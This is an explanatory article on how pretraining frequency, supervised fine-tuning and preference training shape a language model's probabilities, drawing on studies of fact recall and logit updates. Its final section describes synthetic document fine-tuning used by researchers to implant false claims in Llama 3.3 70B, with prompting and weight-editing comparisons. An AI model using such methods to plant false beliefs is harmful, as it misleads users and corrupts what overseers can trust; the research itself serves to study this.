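# Why Training-Data Frequency Does Not Determine a Language Model's Token Probabilities: The Role of Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement

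## What is a token probability, and how could text frequency set it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build these models, including the ones behind chatbots, in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train the model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it web pages. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, they train it further on chosen examples, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a computer can mark.

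People often explain a chatbot's answers by pretraining alone, saying that the model produces a statement because it appeared often in the training text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, states that patterns overrepresented in the training data become overrepresented in the output. This is a reasonable first description of pretraining. Whether it still holds after post-training depends on what the probabilities refer to and what pretraining tunes them to match.

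### Tokens, logits and softmax

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed and typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo. Common words usually have their own token, and the software splits rare words into several.

Given all the text so far (the context), the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

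$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the context, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. The gap between two tokens' logits is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A gap of 0 means the tokens are equally likely, a gap of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token whose logit stays the same becomes less probable if another token's logit goes up.

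To write, the program draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence $y$ is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Such products shrink fast. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, comes out at about one in a million.

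### From tokens to claims

A figure like that is weak evidence of whether the model will make the sentence's point, because the model could word that point in many other ways. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) raises this objection to studies that look only at raw token probabilities. Its example is the old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Trigram models match token frequencies well but mostly produce gibberish. The paper looks instead at the probability of pieces of information.

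The quantity of interest here is similar. Claim probability is the probability that a model asserts a claim in a given context, summed over all the ways of wording it:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in W} p(y \mid x)$$

where $W$ is the set of answers that assert the claim. Nobody can list $W$ in full, so in practice researchers sample many answers and count, or compare a few fixed wordings.

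Training that changes a model's style can make one wording of a claim less probable while making the claim itself more probable. Suppose somebody asks who was US president in 2006, and the model can give the right answer as a bare name, as a full sentence that begins with the name, or as a sentence that begins "In 2006". Say these have probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.01 before training and 0.05, 0.80 and 0.05 after it. The bare name is now ten times less probable, but the claim's total probability across the three wordings has risen from 0.56 to 0.90.

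Something like this happens in real models. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, gives the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", to two of them. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had pretraining only, continues with George W. Bush and then wanders off to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds the dates of the two terms and stops. Almost everything after the name differs, and the claim is the same. (These are single outputs, so they illustrate the distinction without measuring it.)

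The probability a model gives a claim depends on the context, which can matter even more than wording. *How language models are trained* (University of New Mexico, 2026) shows how a small base model, Ministral-3-8B, responded to a request to list three causes of World War I. The model produced text formatted like a homework-help website, with user numbers and timestamps from 2013, and the extract shown doesn't include a cause. A web page was the likelier continuation of such a bare request, so the output gives little reason to conclude that the model assigns a low probability to the claim that alliances helped bring on the war.

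### What pretraining aims at

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. Training reduces the model's loss, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the text.

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out a standard result that connects this loss to frequency. Averaged over the data, the cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. The constant reflects how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies in the data, meaning how often each token follows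 a given context.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a context appears in 1,000 training documents, and 900 of them continue with answer A and 100 with answer B. If the model gives A the probability $q$ and B the rest, its average loss in this context is

$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln (1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.9$, where the loss is 0.325. An even split gives a higher loss of 0.693. At $q = 0.99$ the loss is 0.470, because the loss on each of the 100 documents with B becomes very large, and at $q = 1$ it is infinite. The model therefore does best when each answer's probability equals its share of the documents, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two logits. This is why *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric: a model can score well only if it covers as much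 as possible of what the reference text contains. The loss does not depend on which answer is true, so if A is a popular mistake and B the correction, the ideal probability of A is still 90%.

### Which frequencies?

Even an ideal base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) does not assign probabilities in proportion to overall counts in its training text. Suppose A appears 5,000 times in the whole corpus and B appears 50,000 times, mostly in documents about other subjects. B is ten times as common, but in the context above an ideal model still gives A nine times the probability of B, because B's appearances elsewhere have no bearing on what follows here.

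Counts on the web are even further off, because developers do not train on the web as they find it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of models whose data and code are all public. After a first round of filtering, the developers had 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. They then discarded the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In such a corpus, a press release that a thousand sites copied in full might appear once, while a good explanatory page might appear seven times. Search engine counts therefore do not measure pretraining frequency, which is how often a claim appears in the text used for pretraining.

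More accurately, a base model's probabilities match how often each token follows the given context. Pretraining roughly aims at this match but achieves it only approximately, partly because most long contexts occur once or never, so there is no frequency to copy and the model has to generalize from similar ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution perfectly. Also, the context in training is always real text, but when the model writes, the context increasingly consists of its own output, and errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier work in which predictions grew more uncertain as the models generated more text.

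People talking about a chatbot usually have a stronger claim in mind than either of these, namely that its probabilities still match the conditional frequencies of the pretraining text after all training is over. The cross-entropy argument doesn't support this claim, because it applies to a model that minimizes its loss on that text, and post-training optimizes for something else. Whether the match holds anyway is an empirical question, and it is the one that matters to anyone who treats a chatbot's answer as a poll of the web.

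### The order of training

Training recipes vary between developers, but most follow the same order of steps. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the sizes are public. It comes with 7 or 32 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and in several versions, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The Olmo 3 corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia. The larger model stopped a little early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues then ran two shorter stages with the same kind of prediction task: 100 billion tokens of selected material (midtraining), and 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the model for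 long documents. Building the base model took over 90% of all the computation. The base model has already seen assistant-style text, because about 6% of the midtraining tokens were instructions with answers and another 8% or so were worked reasoning, much of it written by other language models. Comparing the model before and after post-training can therefore understate the effect of assistant-style text.

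After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with good answers. The RLHF Book explains that SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the ideal solution still reproduces conditional frequencies, but now those of the examples. Olmo 3 Think trained twice on about 2.27 million examples, and Olmo 3 Instruct had 2.15 million. Many of the Think answers came from other companies' models, and the developers filtered out those that mentioned a different developer. Only 290 of the Think prompts deal with the model's own identity. How a set this small can override trillions of tokens depends on how each example moves the logits.

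Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves without a reward model. Think had 200,000 pairs and Instruct had 259,922. In Think's pairs, the preferred answer came from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker related model, with no human comparing them. When Ettinger and colleagues further fine-tuned a development version of the model on the preferred answers alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to make it favour the same answers over the rejected ones, the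 average rose to 72.9. The preferred text was identical in both runs, so its presence in the training data cannot explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning comes last. Developers supply prompts and a scoring method, and the model writes the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check supplies the score, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution to a math problem. Olmo 3 Think used 104,869 prompts at this stage and Olmo 3 Instruct used 171,950, and another language model scored open-ended chat. Many recipes add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, though Olmo 3's does not. The model trains on its own output, weighted by score, so there is no target text whose frequencies it could match.

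### What sampling adds

The probabilities used to pick each token also depend on a setting that involves no training. Most software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the 90/10 example unchanged, and a temperature of 2 flattens it to 75/25. At 0.6, which Ettinger and colleagues used to evaluate their finished models, A rises to about 97.5%. At 0.1, which the University of New Mexico demonstration used, B appears about once in 3.5 billion draws.

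Many systems also trim the list of candidates. The Olmo 3 evaluations used a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. A temperature of 0.6, applied first, raises A above 95% by itself, so top-p discards B. Someone could then ask the question a thousand times and get A every time, even though the model gives B a probability of 10%.

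## How well does frequency predict what a model says before post-training?

Researchers can predict fairly well how accurately a base model will answer questions about large groups of facts by counting how often those facts appear in its training text. Predictions for single facts are much weaker, and some of the failures follow a pattern.

Frequency can matter as an answer's share of the continuations in a given context or as the number of times the answer appears. The cross-entropy argument concerns only the share. If a corpus gives a person's birthplace ten times and never gives a different one, the ideal probability of that answer is close to 1, just as it would be after ten thousand mentions. Real models need the repetition because each example changes them only slightly. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia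 (2026) explain that the average adjustment a fact causes during training is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact causes few and irregular adjustments, and later training on more common material can overwrite them. The model can also lower its loss with a generic guess. In the survey's example, it predicts "peasant" for anyone born in 18th-century France.

The number of times a claim appears in the training data affects whether the model learns it at all, while how often it appears relative to rival answers affects how much probability the model gives it. Most studies of factual knowledge measure the total count.

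### Claims, entities and co-occurrence

Ideally, researchers would count how often a corpus states a claim, such as that Dante was born in Florence. Nobody can do this exactly, because a text can word the claim in so many ways. Counting mentions of Dante or of Florence is easier, but the count for Florence includes guidebooks that never mention Dante. Researchers usually compromise by counting the documents that mention both, a measure called co-occurrence.

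Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied this method to 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. They used software that links each name in a text to a database entry, so that different names for the same person count together. For each question in two sets of trivia questions, they counted the documents that contained both the main entity in the question and the main one in the answer. They then read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. At that rate, a co-occurrence count of 1,000 corresponds to about 330 documents that support the claim.

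Co-occurrence is a rough predictor of accuracy, but it is better than counts of single entities. When Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. A famous name in the question therefore doesn't help if it rarely appears with the answer in the corpus.

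Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) reached the same conclusion with cleaner data. They labelled the mentions of each person, place and thing in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" or "he", then trained small models of up to 1 billion parameters on that text alone. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one. It also predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, which earlier studies often used as a stand-in for popularity.

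Training-data counts are very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus used to train the model OLMo 2 13B. A few names, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the great majority appear far less often.

### Accuracy rises with the count

The largest model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the training corpus had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. Every other model they tested showed the same trend. But on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest model in its family, so the number of relevant documents does not by itself determine how likely a model is to answer correctly.

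Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves by looking at how well people answered the same questions with the relevant text in front of them. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where the models did worst.

A retraining test gives stronger evidence that the documents themselves matter. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document in which a question's two entities appeared together, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

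The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse in general, which is probably too little to explain the drop. The test does show that the model needed those documents. It doesn't show how much accuracy each additional document buys, since the researchers removed all of them at once. (Nor does a wrong answer prove that a model has stored nothing: Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, found internal traces of rare facts that post-trained models often failed to express.)

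These results apply to questions that the model answers from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues put a Wikipedia passage containing the answer into the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, so one paragraph in the prompt can make up for thousands of documents missing from the training data. The trend also reversed, with the models doing slightly worse on facts that appeared in more training documents.

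The context doesn't always override what a model learned in training, though. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and recorded whether it continued with the false answer. It did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

### Languages and stages of training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one model, OLMo 7B, through pretraining. They tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at regular intervals and counted how many documents in the corpus contained both the subject and the answer, as written in each language. After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a right answer was 0.93, where 1 would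 be a perfect straight line, so each tenfold increase in frequency added roughly the same amount to that probability. The correlation was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 steps but had reached 0.95 by step 30,000.

This is about as strong as the evidence for frequency gets, but it describes facts in aggregate. Liu and colleagues also used each fact's count alone to predict whether the model would recall it, with the best possible cutoff for each language. Accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents gave 82% accuracy, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate.

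Many of the misses were facts below the cutoff that the model still got right, including 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same fact is usually common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of these facts were closer to the English versions than were its representations of rare facts it got wrong. Many concern continents or religions, where there are few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses. If transfer is the main cause, counting how often a fact appears in one language misses much of the model's relevant exposure to it.

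Frequency is also an imperfect guide to what a model retains. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and noted which facts it had learned or forgotten since the previous test. They grouped the facts by how many passages in that interval mentioned both of a fact's entities. The model learned frequent facts more often, but it also forgot them more often, partly because it had learned more of them and so had more to forget. Even among facts with more than 1,000 such passages, it forgot 5.2%. It learned 8% of the facts with only 1 to 10.

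Timing and wording seem to account for some of the variation. The model learned the largest share of facts in the final stretch of training. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had a higher proportion of passages that mentioned both entities by name instead of using a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not test the effect of wording by rewriting passages, so this link is only a correlation.

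### The same fact under another name or in reverse

A model's answer depends on more than how often the corpus states a fact, because rephrasing the question can change the answer. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of a question's subject. The base model Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. In a preliminary test on this model, 23.7% of such pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. Changes in spelling or punctuation did little harm, but abbreviations and alternative names did more.

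Nishida and colleagues then separated the frequency of a name from the total frequency of the person or thing it refers to. For questions that used the standard Wikipedia title, the total count still correlated with Pythia-12B's accuracy after they controlled for the title's frequency (0.148). The title's frequency had practically no correlation of its own (−0.009). For alternative names, both counts had some predictive value. Models apparently pool some, but not all, of what they learn across different names. The correlations are also small, so here too a count of entity mentions is a weak predictor of any single answer.

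The order in which a question names two things can also affect the model's answer. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 2 32B on relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, asking whether A is married to B and, separately, whether B is married to A. When the corpus mentioned A more than 100,000 times and B at most 1,000 times, the model confirmed 70.9% of the marriages if the question put the famous spouse first and 45.0% if it put the obscure one first. When both spouses were famous, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

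The two questions express the same claim about the same two people, so the names' co-occurrence count is identical and can't explain the gap. A general tendency to answer yes can't explain it either, since it would raise both figures. He and colleagues suggest that famous people appear more often as the subject of a sentence, which gives a model more practice in going from the famous name to the obscure one. The effect was also present for siblings and twin towns, but it was negligible for places that share a border when one of them was very rare. The researchers used post-trained versions of the models, which follow instructions to answer in one word, so the experiment can't rule out that post-training contributed to the gap.

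### When the more common word is wrong

A co-occurrence count contains no information about how two things are related. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how this affects a model's errors. They gave the base model GPT-J 6B unfinished sentences such as "Bell Labs is owned by" and compared its choices with counts from its training corpus. The model chose Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, over the correct answer, Nokia, which appeared with it in 1,744. For the birthplace of a man named Tim Mitchell, it chose London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19).

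Kang and Choi also built a baseline that ignores the relation. From the possible answers for each type of question, it picks the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. The baseline was right about 60% of the time, as good as GPT-J 6B. Much of what looks like factual knowledge on such a test could therefore come from word association.

In 38% of the model's errors, the word it chose appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. Among errors where the right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, the figure was 95%. A high figure is expected there, because almost any plausible wrong answer will have a higher count than one near zero. In the other 62% of all errors, the chosen word was no more common alongside the subject than the right answer, so co-occurrence doesn't explain those mistakes.

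Fine-tuning raised accuracy overall but did not remove the link between accuracy and co-occurrence, even for facts in the fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Li and Wu offer a reason in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, arguing that models trained on a small amount of text about new facts tend to learn which words appear together instead of the relation between them.

### When right and wrong answers are equally common

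In all of these studies, some facts are more common than others. Testing whether a model leans towards the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common requires artificial text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, including arithmetic, equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

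The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This test has a flaw. Suppose that errors can take ten forms. A model that reproduces the overall proportions of right and wrong but can't tell which error goes with which problem gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%. It wins every comparison without favouring the truth at all. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. If $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the correct share is

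$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take. The table gives the average scores over four training runs. In the random condition, each wrong solution contains an unpredictable error. In the consistent condition, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem.

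| Parameters | Random errors, usual pairwise test | Random errors, correct share | Consistent false rule, correct share (solutions of equal length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, or log-odds of about 0.36, compared with 0 for frequency matching. It therefore gave correct solutions more probability than their frequency predicts, though the effect was far smaller than the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models showed no such effect. Their scores below 50% don't show a bias towards the errors in the text, because small models also give probability to wrong solutions that never appeared there. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on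 a related set of problems with no false rule, it still gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions.

On another corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the smallest model scored 50.2%, and the advantage was already visible at 12 million parameters. The advantage doesn't seem to keep growing with model size, since models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8% on new problems.

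The advantage disappeared when the errors followed a consistent rule. Across the full set of problems, the correct share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was close to 50%, as the table shows.

A plausible explanation is that a model has to memorize each random error because it can't work the error out from the problem, whereas one correct method covers thousands of problems. A consistent false method covers just as many, so the correct one loses its advantage. Krestnikov originally explained this through compression, proposing that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but the experiments designed to confirm that idea failed to do so. One experiment made the false rule progressively longer to describe by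 basing it on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct share should have risen as the table grew, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

The 55.6% figure is also an exception to the main result, because correct solutions still had an advantage over a rule with one constant, even though that is a single consistent rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

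Predictability has better support from a further experiment, in which the wrong solutions came from the same set of possible errors, but a digit visible in the problem determined which error appeared. With 474 million parameters, the correct share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was chosen at random. The model still gave the correct solution more probability than the error the rule selected, and the fall may partly reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic. Outside the laboratory, popular misconceptions, such as those in the benchmark TruthfulQA, are consistent errors that many people repeat in much the same form.

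Frequency had a strong effect throughout. When 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text but well short of a majority.

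## How can a small fine-tuning set outweigh a large pretraining corpus?

Each training example changes a model by an amount that depends on how low a probability the model currently assigns it, regardless of the size of the corpus that came before. If the model's probabilities were instead a running tally of its training text, the 290 prompts about Olmo 3 Think's own identity would have almost no effect after trillions of pretraining tokens.

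### How one example moves the logits

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. Written in terms of the logits, the loss for a target token $y$ is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating this with respect to the logit of any token $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The gradient on each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, scaled by a step size $\eta$:

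$$z_i \leftarrow z_i - \eta\,(p_i - t_i)$$

The target token's logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own token's probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the factor $1 - p_y$ puts the most weight on improbable tokens. If the model already gives the target a probability near 1, the update changes almost nothing.

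In the earlier example, 900 documents gave answer A and 100 gave answer B, so an ideal base model assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Suppose every fine-tuning example gives B, and each update changes the two logits directly with a step size of 1. The first update raises B's logit by 0.9 and lowers A's by 0.9, which cuts the log-odds of A over B from 2.20 to 0.40.

| Updates towards B | Log-odds of A over B | Probability of B | Size of the next push on each logit |
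|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 69% | 0.31 |
| 3 | −1.42 | 81% | 0.19 |

In a tally of documents, it would take about 500 more documents with answer B to reach 40%, and about 1,900 to reach 69%.

A far rarer answer needs only a few more updates. If B starts at one in a million, the log-odds against it are 13.8, and each early update reduces them by almost 2. After eight updates, B's probability is about 72%. Pretraining frequency sets the starting log-odds, but these grow only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so even a million-to-one ratio takes relatively few updates to overcome.

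### Why the earlier documents don't push back

During pretraining, the probabilities settled at 90/10 because the updates towards A and B cancelled on average at that split. Nine examples in ten showed A, and each moved the logits towards A by 0.1. The remaining one in ten showed B and moved them towards B by 0.9. Fine-tuning on B alone removes the updates towards A, so the probability of B rises.

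The 900 documents with answer A shaped the model's parameters, also called weights, and later training changes those weights or adds to them. The model doesn't consult the documents again or count them against the new examples. Their number therefore doesn't restore answer A, and a new claim doesn't have to outnumber them to replace it.

How easily new examples override the old ones also depends on the loss. Li and colleagues compared the standard loss with one that maximizes the probability $p$ instead of its logarithm. This changes the gradient on the target's logit from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so in the example above the first update would raise B from 10% to only 11.7%, and an answer that started at one in a million would hardly move.

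When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked math solutions with the standard loss, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 22.7%. When they excluded from the loss every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2, the score rose to 38.2% instead. The model already had much relevant knowledge, and training it to reproduce the least expected parts of other people's solutions apparently interfered with that knowledge. The standard loss worked better on text puzzles unlike anything in pretraining, because the model had little useful knowledge to protect.

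*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes the same property by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model must produce an answer before training can reward it. SFT is mathematically equivalent to rewarding the example answer with a weight of one divided by the model's probability of producing it. If that probability is 1%, the model produces the answer about once in 100 attempts, and the weight of 100 makes up for the 99 attempts that earn no reward. SFT can therefore teach an answer that the model would almost never give by itself.

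### What the two-answer example leaves out

No real training run adjusts the logits of one question in isolation. It changes weights that the model uses in every context, so training on one question also affects the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect into parts. For a small step, training on answer $y$ in context $x$ changes the log-probabilities in another context $x'$ by approximately

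$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient from above, the predicted probabilities minus the target. $K$ measures how similarly the model treats the two contexts, meaning how much a weight change that affects its output in one also affects its output in the other. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops this framework, $K$ stayed fairly stable over training in an experiment with handwritten digits, while $G$ changed.

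Suppose the first update has half as much effect on a rephrased version of the question. B then rises from 10% to 21% for that version, compared with 40% for the original wording. If the update has a twentieth of the effect on a distantly related question, B reaches only 11%. Training can therefore make a claim very probable in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning examples and barely more probable elsewhere.

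*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* proposes that the spillover also contributes to some false answers after fine-tuning, because a model may use facts or phrases from the answer to one question when it answers another.

The other simplification is that each answer is a single token. Real answers contain many tokens, each with its own gradient. The first can matter most because all the later ones depend on it. Once a model has begun with "Yes", for example, it is unlikely to go on to explain why the answer is no. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) limits its analysis of fine-tuning to the first token of an answer.

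### Order, repetition, learning rate and chat format

The order of training examples affects the final probabilities, whereas it would make no difference to a tally of documents. Starting again from 90% A and 10% B with a step size of 1, training on one example of A and then one of B leaves B at 36%, while the opposite order leaves it at 23%. The later example has more influence, which favors post-training because it comes last. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes older methods of measuring a training example's influence for ignoring the effect of order.

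Each time an example is repeated, it changes the weights again, but by a smaller amount. The learning rate, $\eta$ in the formula, scales each update. Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.1 increases the number of updates B needs to overtake A from two to 16. Actual learning rates are much smaller, such as 0.00001, but they apply to weights, and small changes to a great many weights at once can change a logit substantially. A higher learning rate or more repetition strengthens a new claim but risks damaging unrelated abilities.

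The format of fine-tuning examples determines where their updates have the most effect. Nearly all of these examples contain the special markers that chat software puts around each message, which ordinary web pages lack. The examples therefore share a context that pretraining hardly covered and in which people later use the model. This makes it easier for a few examples to govern a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves without the markers.

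### Implanting false claims

Researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to test how far such updates can go against what a model already knows. They have one language model write thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then fine-tune another model to predict them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model, with a separate fine-tuning run for each claim. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

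| Grade | Number of claims | Example (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

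For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including invented studies and consequences. A language model then planned types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80 per claim. The Olmo 3 pretraining corpus is about 300,000 times as large.

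Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents, because a model trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. They also put a tag at the start of each synthetic document but didn't train the model to produce the tag. The model still learned the claim, but brought it up unprompted mainly after the tag. They trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The original weights therefore still stored everything the model had learned in pretraining, but the additional weights changed its answers.

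For comparison, the researchers also tried to change what a model asserts by prompting it and by editing its weights directly. For the prompts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. For the weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer of the model that holds a fact and changes that layer's weights so that the subject leads to a new answer. It limits the change so that other facts are disturbed as little as possible.

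The paper asks whether models "believe" the implanted claims. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* warns that a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, checkable beliefs. In terms of claim probability, the question is whether the false claim stays probable across many contexts, including ones that present reasons to reject it.

### Does the claim spread to other contexts?

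Slocum and colleagues tested the model indirectly in three ways. They gave it practical tasks in which the false claim would matter, asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning it, and asked for rough numerical estimates that depend on it. For example, after training on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

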